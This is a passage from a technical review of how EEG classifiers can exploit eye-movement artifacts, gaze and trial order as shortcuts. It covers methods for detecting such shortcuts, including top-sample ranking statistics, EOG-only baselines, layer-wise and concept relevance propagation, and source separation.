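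To test such measures, Oikarinen and colleagues made correct explanations too broad by marking random extra inputs as fitting. This never lowered the recall, but it almost always lowered the correlation between the explanation and the activation over all inputs. When half of the inputs came from the top of the ranking and half were random, the correlation fell in only 60% of cases. A few random epochs are therefore useful for comparison with the top ones, but pooling the two groups as if they were an ordinary sample distorts the correlation.

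The same group showed how to correct for this in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They gave raters more of the informative inputs, then weighted each input to compensate for its higher chance of selection. This reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. They used the method to compare five ways of explaining neurons in image models. The best one's explanations had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activations. The group suspects that some of the others did worse because they describe only the highest activations.

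The correlation between the presence of an artifact and the logit can be zero even when samples with artifacts fill the top of the ranking. This happens if artifacts raise some logits and lower others without changing the average. Recording the direction and size of each eye movement, instead of just its presence, can reveal such an effect.

### Counting artifacts in the top samples

The simplest check is to compare how often artifacts occur among the top samples and in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 10% of all epochs contain ocular artifacts. If eye movements have nothing to do with the ranking, the top 20 should contain about two. The chance of finding k of them is

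P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k epochs out of 20. Adding up the probabilities from 6 to 20 gives 1.1%, so six or more would be surprising. Three or more would not be, since that has a chance of 32%.

For a single top epoch, the chance is 10%. The drifting epoch in the sex study is therefore weak evidence unless such drifts are rare. They may well be common in children resting with closed eyes, and Truong and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

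The calculation assumes that the 20 epochs are independent, which fails if they come from a few people. As an extreme example, suppose 10% of people have eye movements in every epoch and everyone else has none. The overall rate is still 10%. If the top 20 consist of seven, seven and six epochs from three people, a single person with eye movements is enough to reach six. The chance that at least one of the three is such a person is

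1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

The same count that was surprising for 20 separate people is unremarkable when many of the epochs come from the same few people. One remedy is to allow only one epoch per person in the list. Another is to compare each person's highest-ranking epochs with their other epochs. This comparison removes differences between people, but it can miss an artifact that runs through someone's whole recording and raises all their logits.

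The base rate has to come from the same pool as the ranking. For a list of correctly classified girls, it should be the rate among all correctly classified girls. The estimate also has to be accurate. If researchers check only 20 random epochs and find two artifacts, comparing that with 6 artifacts in a top-20 list gives a one-sided p-value of 12% in Fisher's exact test. If they find 20 in 200 random epochs instead, the p-value is 2%.

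A person who knows that an epoch topped the ranking may look harder for artifacts in it, so the labelling should be blind. Researchers can mix the top epochs with random ones and others from the middle and bottom of the ranking, hide the ranks and classes, and have two people label all of them independently. The EOG, if recorded, should be visible for every epoch or for none. The lower-ranked epochs show whether artifacts become steadily more common as the logit rises or are common at both extremes. The second pattern would suggest that artifacts make the logits more variable rather than consistently higher.

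If artifacts are clearly more common among the top-activating samples than in the rest of the data, coincidence is unlikely. But several explanations remain possible. The classifier may use the artifact as a shortcut, the artifact may raise the activation without carrying class information, it may be imperfectly subtracted, or it may just tend to occur alongside the real cause.

### Clean top samples don't clear a classifier

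Conversely, a list of normal-looking epochs doesn't show that a classifier doesn't use artifacts. If the classifier ignored eye movements and they occurred in 10% of epochs, the top 20 would have a 12% chance of containing none. More importantly, a classifier can use artifacts that don't appear in the list.

A neuron can respond to more than one thing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) shows a neuron in an image network whose top patches fall into two visibly different groups of similar size. If an EEG neuron responds to both theta activity and drifts, and theta produces slightly higher logits, the top 20 samples may all show theta. The drifts might appear only from rank 50 onwards and still decide the class of many epochs.

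The absence of an artifact from the top samples can also be a sign that the network uses it. If boys blink more than girls during a task, and the network has learned to treat a lack of blinks as a sign of a girl, the top female epochs will contain no blinks. The male ranking would probably reveal this, which is a good reason to inspect both classes.

Muscle activity and the spikes from microsaccades are hard to see, so a list of top-activating samples that looks clean to an experienced reader may still be full of both.

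### When an artifact belongs to the task

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label but that the classifier isn't meant to use, so whether an artifact is a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose.

Researchers have adapted activation maximization to a convolutional network that assigns sleep stages from raw EEG, adjusting the spectral content of a synthetic sample instead of its individual voltages. The resulting samples included patterns known to accompany each stage, but those for wakefulness suggested that the network may have relied mainly on eye and motion artifacts. Features that are present but don't contribute to the activation are less of a problem in synthetic samples. However, the source of a feature is harder to identify, because eye movements, body movements and slow brain waves overlap in frequency.

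If the network did rely on these artifacts, that would not necessarily be a fault. People who are awake blink and move, and technicians who score sleep by hand look at eye movements and muscle tone as well as EEG. These signals are legitimate evidence for a hospital that wants to know how long a patient slept, though they could cause errors with patients who lie awake without moving. They would mislead a researcher who wants to learn how the brain's activity changes on waking.

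Cui and colleagues found similar cases with a network trained to distinguish alert from drowsy drivers, using data from 11 people in a driving simulator. The network used high-frequency muscle noise as evidence of alertness and correctly classified many of the noisy samples as alert. This makes sense because tense scalp muscles are a sign of wakefulness, and their signal is much easier to detect than the faint beta activity of an alert brain. Rapid blinks were also a sign of alertness. For one participant, removing the eye activity lowered accuracy by about 0.3.

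In a different dataset, people spelled words by focusing on letters on a screen, and a network classified from their EEG whether the computer had picked the right letter. The network again used blinks, here as evidence that the letter was right. Cui and colleagues suggest that people blinked in relief after staring at the screen. They recommend removing these blinks because the network is supposed to detect the brain's response to an error. They illustrate both cases with selected samples and don't report how many of the network's decisions depended on artifacts.

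The two recommendations differ because the systems have different purposes. A drowsiness alarm only has to identify the driver's state correctly, so it can use blinks as long as they remain a reliable sign outside the simulator. Relying on muscle noise is riskier, since the alarm might classify a drowsy driver who is chewing gum as alert. A speller may have to work for a paralysed person who blinks differently or not at all, and a network that depends on blinks would fail for that person.

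Truong and colleagues wanted to use the sex classifier to find differences between male and female brains, so any reliance on eye movements would defeat its purpose, however accurate it made the network. But removing all eye activity wouldn't be enough. If one sex was drowsier during the recordings, the network could still use the extra theta activity, which comes from the brain but reflects how sleepy the children were.

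## When eye movements predict the label

In some EEG experiments, people look in different directions depending on the class. Their eye signals then predict the label, so a classifier can be accurate without detecting the intended brain activity. To show that this has happened, researchers need evidence that the eye signals predict the label and that the classifier relies on them. Some of the clearest experiments concern attention to speech.

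### Looking towards the speaker

Engineers hope to build hearing aids that use EEG to detect which speaker the wearer is listening to, and then amplify only that voice. Some decoders try to tell from a few seconds of EEG whether a person is attending to the left or the right. But people tend to look towards the speaker they are listening to, and some widely used datasets were recorded with little restriction on where people looked.

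Rotaru, Geirnaert and colleagues separated the direction of gaze from the direction of attention in *EEG-based decoding of the spatial focus of auditory attention*. Sixteen people heard two talks at once through earphones, one from the far left and one from the far right, and listened to one of them. Each trial lasted ten minutes, and the speakers swapped sides after five. Participants completed two trials in each of four visual conditions, except for three people who skipped the condition with the moving crosshair.

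The decoder uses a method called common spatial patterns. It searches for a weighted sum of the channels whose power differs as much as possible between the two classes:

w = argmax (wᵀR₁w) / (wᵀR₂w).

Here w holds the channel weights, and R₁ and R₂ are the covariance matrices of the channels during attention to the left and to the right. A linear classifier then predicts the direction of attention from the power of several such weighted sums of channels. The table shows the median accuracy for five-second windows, where guessing would give 50%.

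| Condition | Visual task | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static video | Watch the attended speaker on the side the voice comes from | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Moving video | Follow a video of the attended speaker that moves randomly left and right | 66.4% | 56.9% |
| Moving target and noise | Follow a randomly moving crosshair, with background babble | 63.8% | 50.0% |
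| No visuals | Look at the centre of a black screen | 69.6% | 51.1% |

When the group trained the decoder on other people, it performed significantly above chance only with the static video, where gaze and attention pointed the same way. A gaze signal would explain this well, because looking left affects different people's EEG in similar ways. The group also considered that listening is harder while the eyes follow something else, but this can't fully explain the result, because accuracy was only 51.1% with the black screen, where there was nothing to follow.

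Power doesn't depend on a signal's sign, so leftward and rightward eye movements with exactly opposite voltages have the same power. The decoder therefore probably didn't use the polarity of the eye signal to determine the direction of gaze. It would need a signal whose power differs between the two directions, such as muscle activity on one side or the brain's response to what the person sees there.

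Another problem with the same-person accuracies is that the group cut the recordings into 60-second segments and divided them randomly between training and testing. People listened to one side for five minutes at a time, so most test segments came from a stretch that was also in the training data. A decoder could recognize the stretch from any quirk of the recording, known as a trial fingerprint, and get the direction right without detecting attention. When the group trained on one trial and tested on the other trial of the same condition, the median accuracy fell to 41–45% in all four conditions.

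In this test, the decoder reached only 43% even on the static video, so the gaze signal didn't help there. The decoder had ten minutes of training data, compared with about 300 minutes when the group trained it on other people. The group had also adjusted the classifier's threshold to each new person, which can correct for shifts between recordings.

The early version of the paper presented the same-person results as evidence that the decoder can find attention-related brain activity without relying on gaze. The published version, *What are we really decoding?* (2024), instead emphasizes that gaze and trial fingerprints can inflate accuracy.

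### Checking that the listeners paid attention

KU Leuven, the Belgian university that released the dataset, later added a note that various decoders published by other groups do not perform significantly above chance on these recordings, particularly in the two conditions with a moving target. According to the note, people often blame the dataset for such failures, suggesting that it is too small, that its conditions differ too much, or that the listeners couldn't follow such complicated instructions.

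Geirnaert, Rotaru and colleagues (2024), in *Linear stimulus reconstruction works on the KU Leuven audiovisual, gaze-controlled auditory attention*, dataset, tested these explanations with a simple method that doesn't classify directions. It estimates the envelope of the attended speech, which is the rise and fall of its loudness:

ŝ(t) = Σ_c Σ_l d_c(l) × x_c(t + l),

where x_c is the voltage on channel c, l is a delay of up to 400 milliseconds and d_c(l) is a weight learned from training data. The program compares the estimate ŝ with the envelopes of both speakers and chooses the one with the higher correlation.

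With 60-second windows, this method identified the attended speaker 86.5% of the time in trials left out of training. When Geirnaert and colleagues left a whole visual condition out of training, accuracy was 85.1%, and it was similar for all four conditions. Even a version trained on 16 people from an older dataset reached 70–77%, depending on the condition. The listeners must therefore have followed the instructions, and the conditions are similar enough for one decoder to handle them all.

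These results don't prove that the dataset is large enough to train a deep network to recognize direction from much shorter windows. Geirnaert and colleagues suggest adding the older dataset to the training data. But gaze was hardly restricted in that dataset, so a direction decoder could learn the shortcut from it.

Reconstruction is less vulnerable to the gaze shortcut because a steady gaze to the left resembles neither speaker's envelope. But Rotaru and colleagues cite evidence that people's eye movements follow the sound of attended speech more closely than that of ignored speech, so eye signals might still help with reconstruction.

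KU Leuven advises researchers to report results for each condition separately, because two of the four still allow a decoder to use gaze as a shortcut. A decoder that is 90% accurate on the static video and 50% accurate on the other three conditions would average 60%, which could be mistaken for modest success at decoding attention.

### Labels that follow the order of the trials

A decoder can also predict the direction of attention from when an epoch was recorded. In *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design in EEG recordings*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of ordering trials. Their earlier datasets had a block design, in which people listened to one of four directions for ten trials in a row. For a new dataset, they recorded 16 students with the same speech material but shuffled the 40 trials. The students looked at a fixed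 cross throughout.

The table gives the accuracy of two neural networks on one-second windows of scalp EEG. Guessing would give 25%.

| Network | Direction, block design | Direction, shuffled trials | Position in the session, shuffled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, a convolutional network | 82.5% | 29.4% | 64.1% |
| STANet, a network that learns which channels and times to emphasize | 92.3% | 29.1% | 59.0% |

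For the last column, Yan and colleagues replaced each trial's label with its position in the session, so that the first ten trials formed one class, the next ten another, and so on. The networks predicted these classes well above chance, although the classes had nothing to do with the direction of attention. In a block design, a network that can recognize the part of the session can also predict the direction. Testing on whole trials left out of training doesn't prevent this, because other trials from the same block are still in the training set.

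The networks can't have used slow voltage drifts like those in the top female epoch, because Yan and colleagues kept only frequencies of 14–31 Hz. The networks must have used gradual changes in faster activity, perhaps caused by muscles tensing or electrode contact changing.

These changes may not explain the whole difference between the designs. Position in the session could be predicted with about 60% accuracy, compared with 82.5% and 92.3% for direction in the block design, which was recorded from different people. The brain's response at 8–14 Hz was also more consistent across trials in the block design, so some of the higher accuracy may come from genuine effects of attention. Linear reconstruction performed about equally well with both designs.

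Eye behaviour can also indicate when in the session a sample was recorded. If someone blinks more as they tire, their blink rate helps identify the block. Blinks could then fill the top-activating samples for one direction simply because that direction came last.

### Cues at the side of the screen

Visual cues in movement experiments can let a classifier predict the label from eye movements. In one public dataset, a target appears on the left or right of a screen, and the person clenches the fist on that side or imagines doing so. If people glance at the target, the direction of their eye movements matches the correct hand.

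Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, used these recordings to study LaBraM, a foundation model with 5.8 million weights pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The researchers fine-tuned the model five times on four-second epochs and tested it on people outside the training set. Two runs exceeded 70% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes), and the other three did little better than guessing.

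They then calculated each electrode's relevance, a score for how much it contributed to the output. They first validated the method on a model they had trained to detect heartbeats in EEG. The model's balanced accuracy was 75%. Its relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart, low on the back of the head, where the heart's signal should be strongest. The method can therefore locate a non-brain signal that a model uses, at least in an easy case with a known source.

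In another test, on the best left/right model, they replaced the most relevant channels one by one. This changed the output about 15 times as much as replacing random channels. With a single channel ranking for all epochs, the effect was still 7.6 times as large as for random channels.

In the runs that generalized poorly, relevance centred on the electrodes around the eyes. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, possibly caused by the cues, that failed to generalize. But if glances at the cue reliably revealed the hand, the shortcut should have worked for new people too, because they saw the same cues. These models fitted their training data well, so they may have memorized individual eye signals instead of learning that a leftward glance means the left fist. The relevance maps suggest that eye signals influenced the output, but the near-chance accuracy on new people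 means these signals did little to help predict the hand.

The successful runs relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, towards the front. Signals that differ between left and right are plausible for a task about hands, but the outermost of these electrodes are closer to the brain areas that control eye movements than to those that control the hands. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore suspect that even the successful models used brain activity related to eye movements. The signals could also come from the eyeballs themselves, since a sideways eye movement produces opposite voltages on the two sides of the head.

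They tested how much this region matters by training new models with and without ten electrodes at the sides of the head, running each setup 20 times.

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only the ten at the sides | 63.5% |
| All except those ten | 58.4% |

The difference between the first and last setups was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The medians (73.6% and 53.0%) differed more than the means because runs tended either to succeed clearly or to stay near chance.

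The ten electrodes evidently carry much of the useful information, but the test doesn't show whether it comes from the eyes, muscles or brain. They include C5 and C6, which are next to the electrodes usually placed over the hand areas, so removing them may also have removed brain signals from those areas. Removing ten other electrodes instead would have shown how much accuracy depends simply on the number of electrodes.

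### Training on the eye channels alone

A more direct way to test whether eye signals predict the label is to train a classifier on the EOG channels alone, using the same trials and the same training and test split as the EEG classifier. Researchers can then compare its accuracy with chance and with the EEG classifier's accuracy.

In *Impact of Stimulus Features on the Performance of a Gaze-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*, Reichert, Tellez Ceja and colleagues (2020) did this for a system designed for people who can't move their eyes. Eighteen healthy participants answered yes/no questions. A green cross and a red cross repeatedly appeared on opposite sides of a screen, and participants attended to the green one for "yes" or the red one for "no" while looking at the centre. The system identified 88.5% of the answers correctly from 14 electrodes towards the back of the head.

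The same decoding method applied to the EOG gave an average accuracy of 63.0%. Accuracy exceeded 90% for two participants and was within or slightly above the range expected by chance for the others. Before the experiment, the group had measured how the EOG changed when participants moved their gaze by known angles. Looking directly at the nearest cross, 4 degrees from the centre, would have changed the EOG by about 61 µV. During the task, the average change was below 1.5 µV for 16 participants and below 15 µV for the other two. Those two were apparently moving their eyes by less than 1 degree towards the cross they were attending to.

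Reichert and colleagues think eye movements probably did not control the system. They used only electrodes at the back of the head, though they acknowledge that some eye voltage might have reached these. The EEG there showed the expected brain response to a shift of attention, even in those two participants. EEG decoding was also more accurate than EOG decoding for both of them, but this is weaker evidence, because a classifier that combined brain and eye signals could also outperform one that used the EOG alone.

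Above-chance accuracy from the EOG shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the EEG classifier uses it. Suppose gaze points towards the correct answer in 90 of 100 trials. A classifier that always follows gaze is right in those 90 trials and wrong in the other ten. A classifier that uses only brain activity, and is 90% accurate regardless of gaze, also gets about 90 trials right, including about nine of the ten in which gaze points the wrong way. Trials in which gaze and label disagree can therefore distinguish the two classifiers. In practice, attention may also have wandered in those trials, so an experiment designed to separate gaze from attention gives better evidence.

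Eye signals can predict the label even when the label has no obvious connection with gaze direction. In *EEG Blink Artifacts Can Identify Read Music in Listening and Imagery*, Uppal, Cellier and colleagues (2025) analyzed recordings of musicians who read one of four Bach chorales while hearing or imagining it. They compared the blinks in each trial with those in the same person's other trials and predicted the chorale from the most similar trial. The best accuracy for any participant was 56.8%, compared with about 25% by chance. They tried several settings for the comparison and reported the best, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic. Counting the blinks worked best in most cases. The result doesn't imply that EEG classifiers trained on this dataset use blinks, particularly if researchers removed the blinks first.

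EOG-only decoding can also be above chance for reasons other than gaze. In the experiment by Rotaru and colleagues, it was barely significant in the three conditions where gaze was not supposed to follow attention. The random division of segments could explain this, because EOG recordings have trial fingerprints too. EOG electrodes also pick up some brain activity.

If a classifier performs at chance using only EOG, an eye-movement shortcut is unlikely, provided that the classifier can detect the relevant eye signals. For example, Reichert and colleagues kept only frequencies of 1–12.5 Hz, so their method would miss the high-frequency spikes from the eye muscles.

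For the sex classifier, the same check would train a network on the EOG channels of the closed-eyes recordings and test it on new children. An accuracy near 50% would suggest that eye movements contain little information about sex. A much higher accuracy would be harder to interpret, because EOG channels also record brain activity, which may differ between the sexes too.

### Brain activity caused by gaze

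Where a person looks also affects their brain activity. The P300 speller, for example, lets people spell by attending to letters in a grid on a screen. The rows and columns flash, and a flash of the chosen letter produces a brain response about 300 milliseconds later. In *Does the 'P300' speller depend on eye gaze?* (2010), Brunner, Joshi and colleagues tested 15 people and found that performance depended considerably on gaze direction. Researchers had widely assumed that users only had to attend to the letter, not look at it.

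Chennu, Alsufyani and colleagues (2013), in *The cost of space independence in P300-BCI spellers*, found that the grid speller relied significantly on early visual responses that depend on gaze. These responses come from the brain, so they remain even if a program removes the eyeballs' voltage perfectly. In simplified form, the recorded EEG is

x = s + e(g) + v(g),

where s is the brain activity of interest, g is the direction of gaze, e(g) is the voltage from the eyes and v(g) is brain activity caused by gaze. Removing e(g) leaves s + v(g), which still depends on gaze. A classifier can therefore use gaze as a shortcut even when the cleaned recording contains no eye artifact.

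Yao, Salamanca González and colleagues (2026), in *Eccentricity confound in EEG-based visual attention decoding from gaze-fixated neural tracking*, list three ways eye movements can influence EEG in people watching videos. Some voltage from the eyes may remain after cleaning, the brain has to plan and carry out the movements, and each movement shifts the image on the retina. They cite an earlier study in which attention could be decoded from gaze data alone about as well as from EEG.

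This could be one reason why cleaning made little difference in the static video condition of Rotaru and colleagues' experiment. Removing eye components with ICA lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Subtracting the EOG or keeping only 12–30 Hz caused no significant change. But incomplete cleaning or trial fingerprints could also explain the remaining accuracy.

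Yao and colleagues tested whether EEG follows the motion in a video when viewers don't move their eyes. They asked 14 people to keep looking at a central cross, checked their gaze with an eye tracker, and subtracted the EOG from the EEG. The videos showed stage performers and either stayed in the centre or slowly moved to one side. The EEG still followed the performers' motion, and more closely when participants paid attention to the video, so the earlier results from free viewing were probably not just eye artifacts.

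However, the EEG followed the motion less closely when the performer was further from the cross. So when people can look around freely, a decoder that picks the object with the strongest brain response will tend to pick the one nearest their gaze. The decoder would often be right, because people usually look at what they are attending to, but it could fail for someone who can't move their eyes.

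## Selecting samples by relevance and separating their sources

Unlike a ranking by activation, relevance methods estimate how much a unit contributes to the classifier's output and which part of the epoch activated it. They divide the output for one epoch into shares and assign a share to every unit and every input voltage. Researchers can then rank samples by a unit's share, or add up the shares attributed to eye activity.

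### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the most common of these methods. It starts with the output and works backwards through the layers. At each step, a unit's relevance passes to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j, with z_ij = a_i × w_ij.

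Here a_i is the activation of the lower unit i, w_ij is the weight that connects it to the upper unit j, and R_j is the relevance of unit j.

For example, suppose a network with two hidden units and no biases receives a brain signal of 20 µV and a drift of 200 µV.

| | From the brain signal | From the drift | Activation | Weight to the logit | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
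| Hidden unit 2 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 200 × 0.005 = 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The logit is 6 − 3 = 3. Unit 1 passes 2 of its relevance to the brain signal and 4 to the drift. Unit 2 passes on −2 and −1. The totals are

brain signal: 2 − 2 = 0, and drift: 4 − 1 = 3.

The whole logit comes from the drift, although the brain signal activates both hidden units. The relevances of the inputs add up to the logit, but only approximately if the network has biases, because these account for part of the logit.

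Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. Sturm, Bach and colleagues first applied the method to EEG in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (2016), using networks that classified imagined movements. In their examples of confident, correct decisions, the relevance was concentrated over the brain's movement areas. In wrong or uncertain decisions, it also appeared at the front and back of the head, which they tentatively attributed to eye movements and visual activity. They had kept only frequencies of 9–13 Hz, which rules out slow drifts as the cause but not the faster parts of eye movements.

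### From whole networks to single filters

Concept relevance propagation adds one step to this procedure. When the backward pass reaches a chosen layer, the program sets the relevance of every unit but one to zero, then continues to the input. In the example above, keeping only unit 1 gives a relevance of 2 for the brain signal and 4 for the drift, and keeping only unit 2 gives −2 and −1. The two results add up to the ordinary one, but separately they show that the brain signal affects both units and that its effects cancel.

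Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed this method together with relevance maximization, which selects the samples in which a filter has the most relevance for a given class:

x_top = argmax Σ_i R_i(x | class), over all x in D,

where the sum covers every position i in the filter's map. The list can differ from class to class, whereas a filter's activation is the same whichever class the researcher asks about.

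The two rankings can disagree. Suppose, for example, that filter 1 responds to any slow wave and filter 2 responds to eye-movement signals at the forehead. A unit in the next layer computes max(0, a₁ − a₂) from their activations and passes the result to the logit with a weight of 1.

| Epoch | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Next unit | Relevance of filter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large eye movement | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
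| Theta activity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The epoch with the eye movement comes first in filter 1's activation ranking, but the filter contributes nothing to the logit in that epoch because the next unit is inactive. The relevance ranking puts the theta epoch first and better reflects how the network uses the filter.

However, a signal with zero relevance can still have influence. If the activation of filter 2 in the first epoch fell from 12 to 2, the next unit's value would rise from 0 to 8. The eye movement was holding the unit at zero, but the relevance scores don't reflect this.

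Achtibat and colleagues found that, in image networks, the rankings by activation and by relevance shared fewer than 30% of their top samples, averaged over filters. One filter, for example, responded to both cars and coarse patterns. A photograph of an ambulance activated it most, but there it accounted for only 0.8% of its layer's total absolute relevance and ranked 27th among the layer's filters. It was most relevant in a photograph of an alligator, where it accounted for 5.1% and ranked second.

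Another of their filters is a closer parallel to the artifact problem. The photographs that activated it most showed thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. Those for which it was most relevant mostly showed white lettering, which the network was using as a shortcut for several classes. Someone who looked only at the activation ranking would have missed this shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both rankings, since they measure different things.

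### Why an output neuron gains little

For an output neuron, selecting samples by relevance instead of activation gives almost the same result, because the procedure starts by setting the neuron's relevance equal to its logit. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes removing the softmax step and then dividing up the value that remains. Ranking epochs by their total relevance for the female neuron would therefore reproduce the ranking by logit, apart from small differences due to biases, and the drifting epoch would stay at the top.

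Relevance can still help in other ways. Researchers can start the backward pass from the difference between the two logits. A drift that contributes 4 to both logits then has a relevance of 0, so it no longer appears important for the decision. They can also rank epochs by the relevance of a filter in an earlier layer, where activation and relevance do differ. Or they can keep the original ranking and divide the top epoch's logit among its sources. For the drifting epoch, this would estimate how much of the logit came from the drift, though it would describe only that epoch.

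### Relevance maximization applied to EEG

In *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates*, Eilts, Ivucic and colleagues (2026) used relevance maximization to study EEGNet, a small convolutional network popular in EEG research. They trained it on three two-class tasks.

| Task | People | Channels | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to a story on the left or the right | 16 | 64 | 8 trials of 6 minutes |
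| Imagining a movement of the left or the right hand | 49 | 64 | 100 trials of 3 seconds |
| Directing attention inwards or outwards | 15 | 16 | 72 trials of 15 or 20 seconds |

The listening task was their main example. They filtered the recordings to 1–60 Hz, cut them into three-second windows and standardized each channel. The filter removed most of the slowest drifts, but blinks and faster eye movements remained.

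For each listener, they trained a network on the other 15 and tested it on that listener. They repeated this procedure ten times with different random seeds and ten times with the same seed. With different seeds, accuracy averaged 71% but ranged from 49% to 93% across listeners. For some listeners, the networks did no better than chance, so explanations of those networks may not describe any useful strategy.

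Eilts and colleagues then examined the 16 filters in each network's last convolutional layer. For each filter, they ranked the test listener's windows by relevance and kept the top windows that together made up about 20% of the filter's total relevance. This took between 1 and 10 windows, most often 5. They chose test data because a feature receives high relevance there only if the network uses it for a listener who was not in the training data.

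Each listener contributed 48 minutes, or about 960 windows if they didn't overlap, roughly 480 per class. Five windows, about 1% of a class, thus accounted for a fifth of the relevance. Relevance rankings, like activation rankings, can depend on a few extreme samples.

The selection also included only windows whose true class matched the class being explained. In a preliminary analysis, a few highly relevant windows from one class had tended to dominate the selection for both classes. The restriction solves this problem, but it also excludes windows in which a filter contributed to the wrong answer. Those windows could help show whether eye movements cause the network to misclassify windows.

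To find out whether different networks had learned similar features, Eilts and colleagues ran the selected windows through the network and averaged each filter's activation maps. They reduced these averages to points on a plane, so that similar filters lay close together, and used a program to find clusters. For each class, the filters formed two clusters, and every network contributed filters to both. The other two tasks also produced two clusters per class.

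Eilts and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned patterns that generalize across people and don't depend on specific artifacts. It's plausible that the patterns generalize, although any two of the networks shared 14 of their 15 training listeners, which would make them similar anyway. But the similarity doesn't show that the patterns are independent of artifacts. Looking to the left produces similar voltages in most people, so an eye-movement filter could also appear in every network.

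### Dividing relevance between eyes and brain

Eilts and colleagues pooled each cluster's selected windows and ran ICA on them to identify the underlying sources. They used ICLabel to label the components as brain, eye, muscle and so on. They then converted channel relevance into component relevance and summed the absolute values.

In all four clusters of the listening task, an eye component was among the most relevant components. The highest-ranked components were mostly at the back or right rear of the head, and ICLabel classified them as brain. In one cluster, the top component was at the left front and had no known source. Some components were confined to a single electrode on the right side, and ICLabel classified most of these as channel noise.

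Eilts and colleagues conclude that the important features are "mostly of neural origin" and that eye movements also help the classification. The networks probably used eye signals, since people were free to look towards the voice they were following during the recordings. But the analysis can't establish how much of the output depends on eye signals and how much on brain signals, partly because of how it converts relevance from channels to components.

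A conversion that preserves the total relevance treats the mixing of sources as an extra layer in front of the network. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, describe such a layer for any invertible linear transformation. It converts the input into another form and straight back, so the network's output stays the same, but relevance can now pass to the new form. Eilts and colleagues used it to see which frequencies were relevant. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, give the corresponding rule for sources:

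R(s_i) = s_i × Σ_c W_ci × R(x_c) / x_c,

where s_i is the value of source i, x_c is the voltage on channel c, and W_ci is the proportion in which the source reaches the channel.

For the components, however, Eilts and colleagues describe multiplying the channels' relevance by the ICA matrices, as if relevance were a voltage. This can give a very different result. In the earlier two-channel example, x₁ = brain + eye = 110 µV and x₂ = eye = 100 µV, so ICA recovers the sources as brain = x₁ − x₂ and eye = x₂. The table compares the two conversions for two simple classifiers.

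| Output of the classifier | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Brain and eye, by the rule for sources | Brain and eye, by multiplication, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ = 10 | 110 and −100 | 10 and 0 | 210 and 100 |
| x₂ = 100 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

The first classifier removes the eye signal, yet multiplication gives the eye component about a third of the relevance. Multiplication also gives half of the relevance to the brain in the second classifier, which uses only the eye signal. It can therefore overstate the relevance of either source, so neither the high rank of the eye components nor the higher rank of the brain components is reliable on its own.

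The rule for sources avoids these errors only if the sources are correct. Shama and colleagues tested the rule on simulated EEG. They estimated the sources with a model of the head instead of ICA and reached a spatial accuracy of 69.2%.

Eilts and colleagues also may not have had enough data for ICA. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, 64 channels need 81,920 time points, or about 213 of their windows. One round of training produced 16 networks with 16 filters each. If half of these filters fell into each cluster and each filter selected five windows, each cluster would contain 640 windows. But filters in the same network may have selected the same windows. If all of them selected the same five, only 80 different windows would remain, far fewer than the rule requires. The windows also came from 16 different heads, whereas ICA assumes that each source has one fixed scalp map.

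Taking absolute values also discards the sign of the relevance, so a component with a relevance of +5 in every window gets the same score as one that alternates between +5 and −5. The first consistently supports the class, while the second may just be a disturbance. Ignoring the sign can make sense when comparing networks, because Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues found that relevance maps from different training runs could be almost identical except for a reversed sign. But without the sign, the score can't show whether eye movements helped the networks or misled them.

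Even a correct, signed relevance score wouldn't show that eye movements predict the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, the signals a classifier uses only to remove noise from other signals. Separating the sources solves this problem when the classifier cancels the eye signal exactly, as in the first row of the table. If the cancellation is imperfect, the eye component keeps some relevance.

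The label "brain" doesn't rule out an influence of gaze, because gaze also affects the visual cortex at the back of the head. Eilts and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that the listeners also directed their visual attention towards the voice, since the experiment, unlike the gaze-controlled one described earlier, didn't restrict where they looked.

The frequencies are also consistent with a larger contribution from the eyes. Relevance was highest in the delta band, mainly at the front and right rear of the head, and slow frontal signals are typical of eye movements. These signals could also come from frontal brain activity, which earlier studies have linked to auditory attention. Comparing them with EOG recordings would help distinguish the two sources.

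### Concept vectors for eye movements

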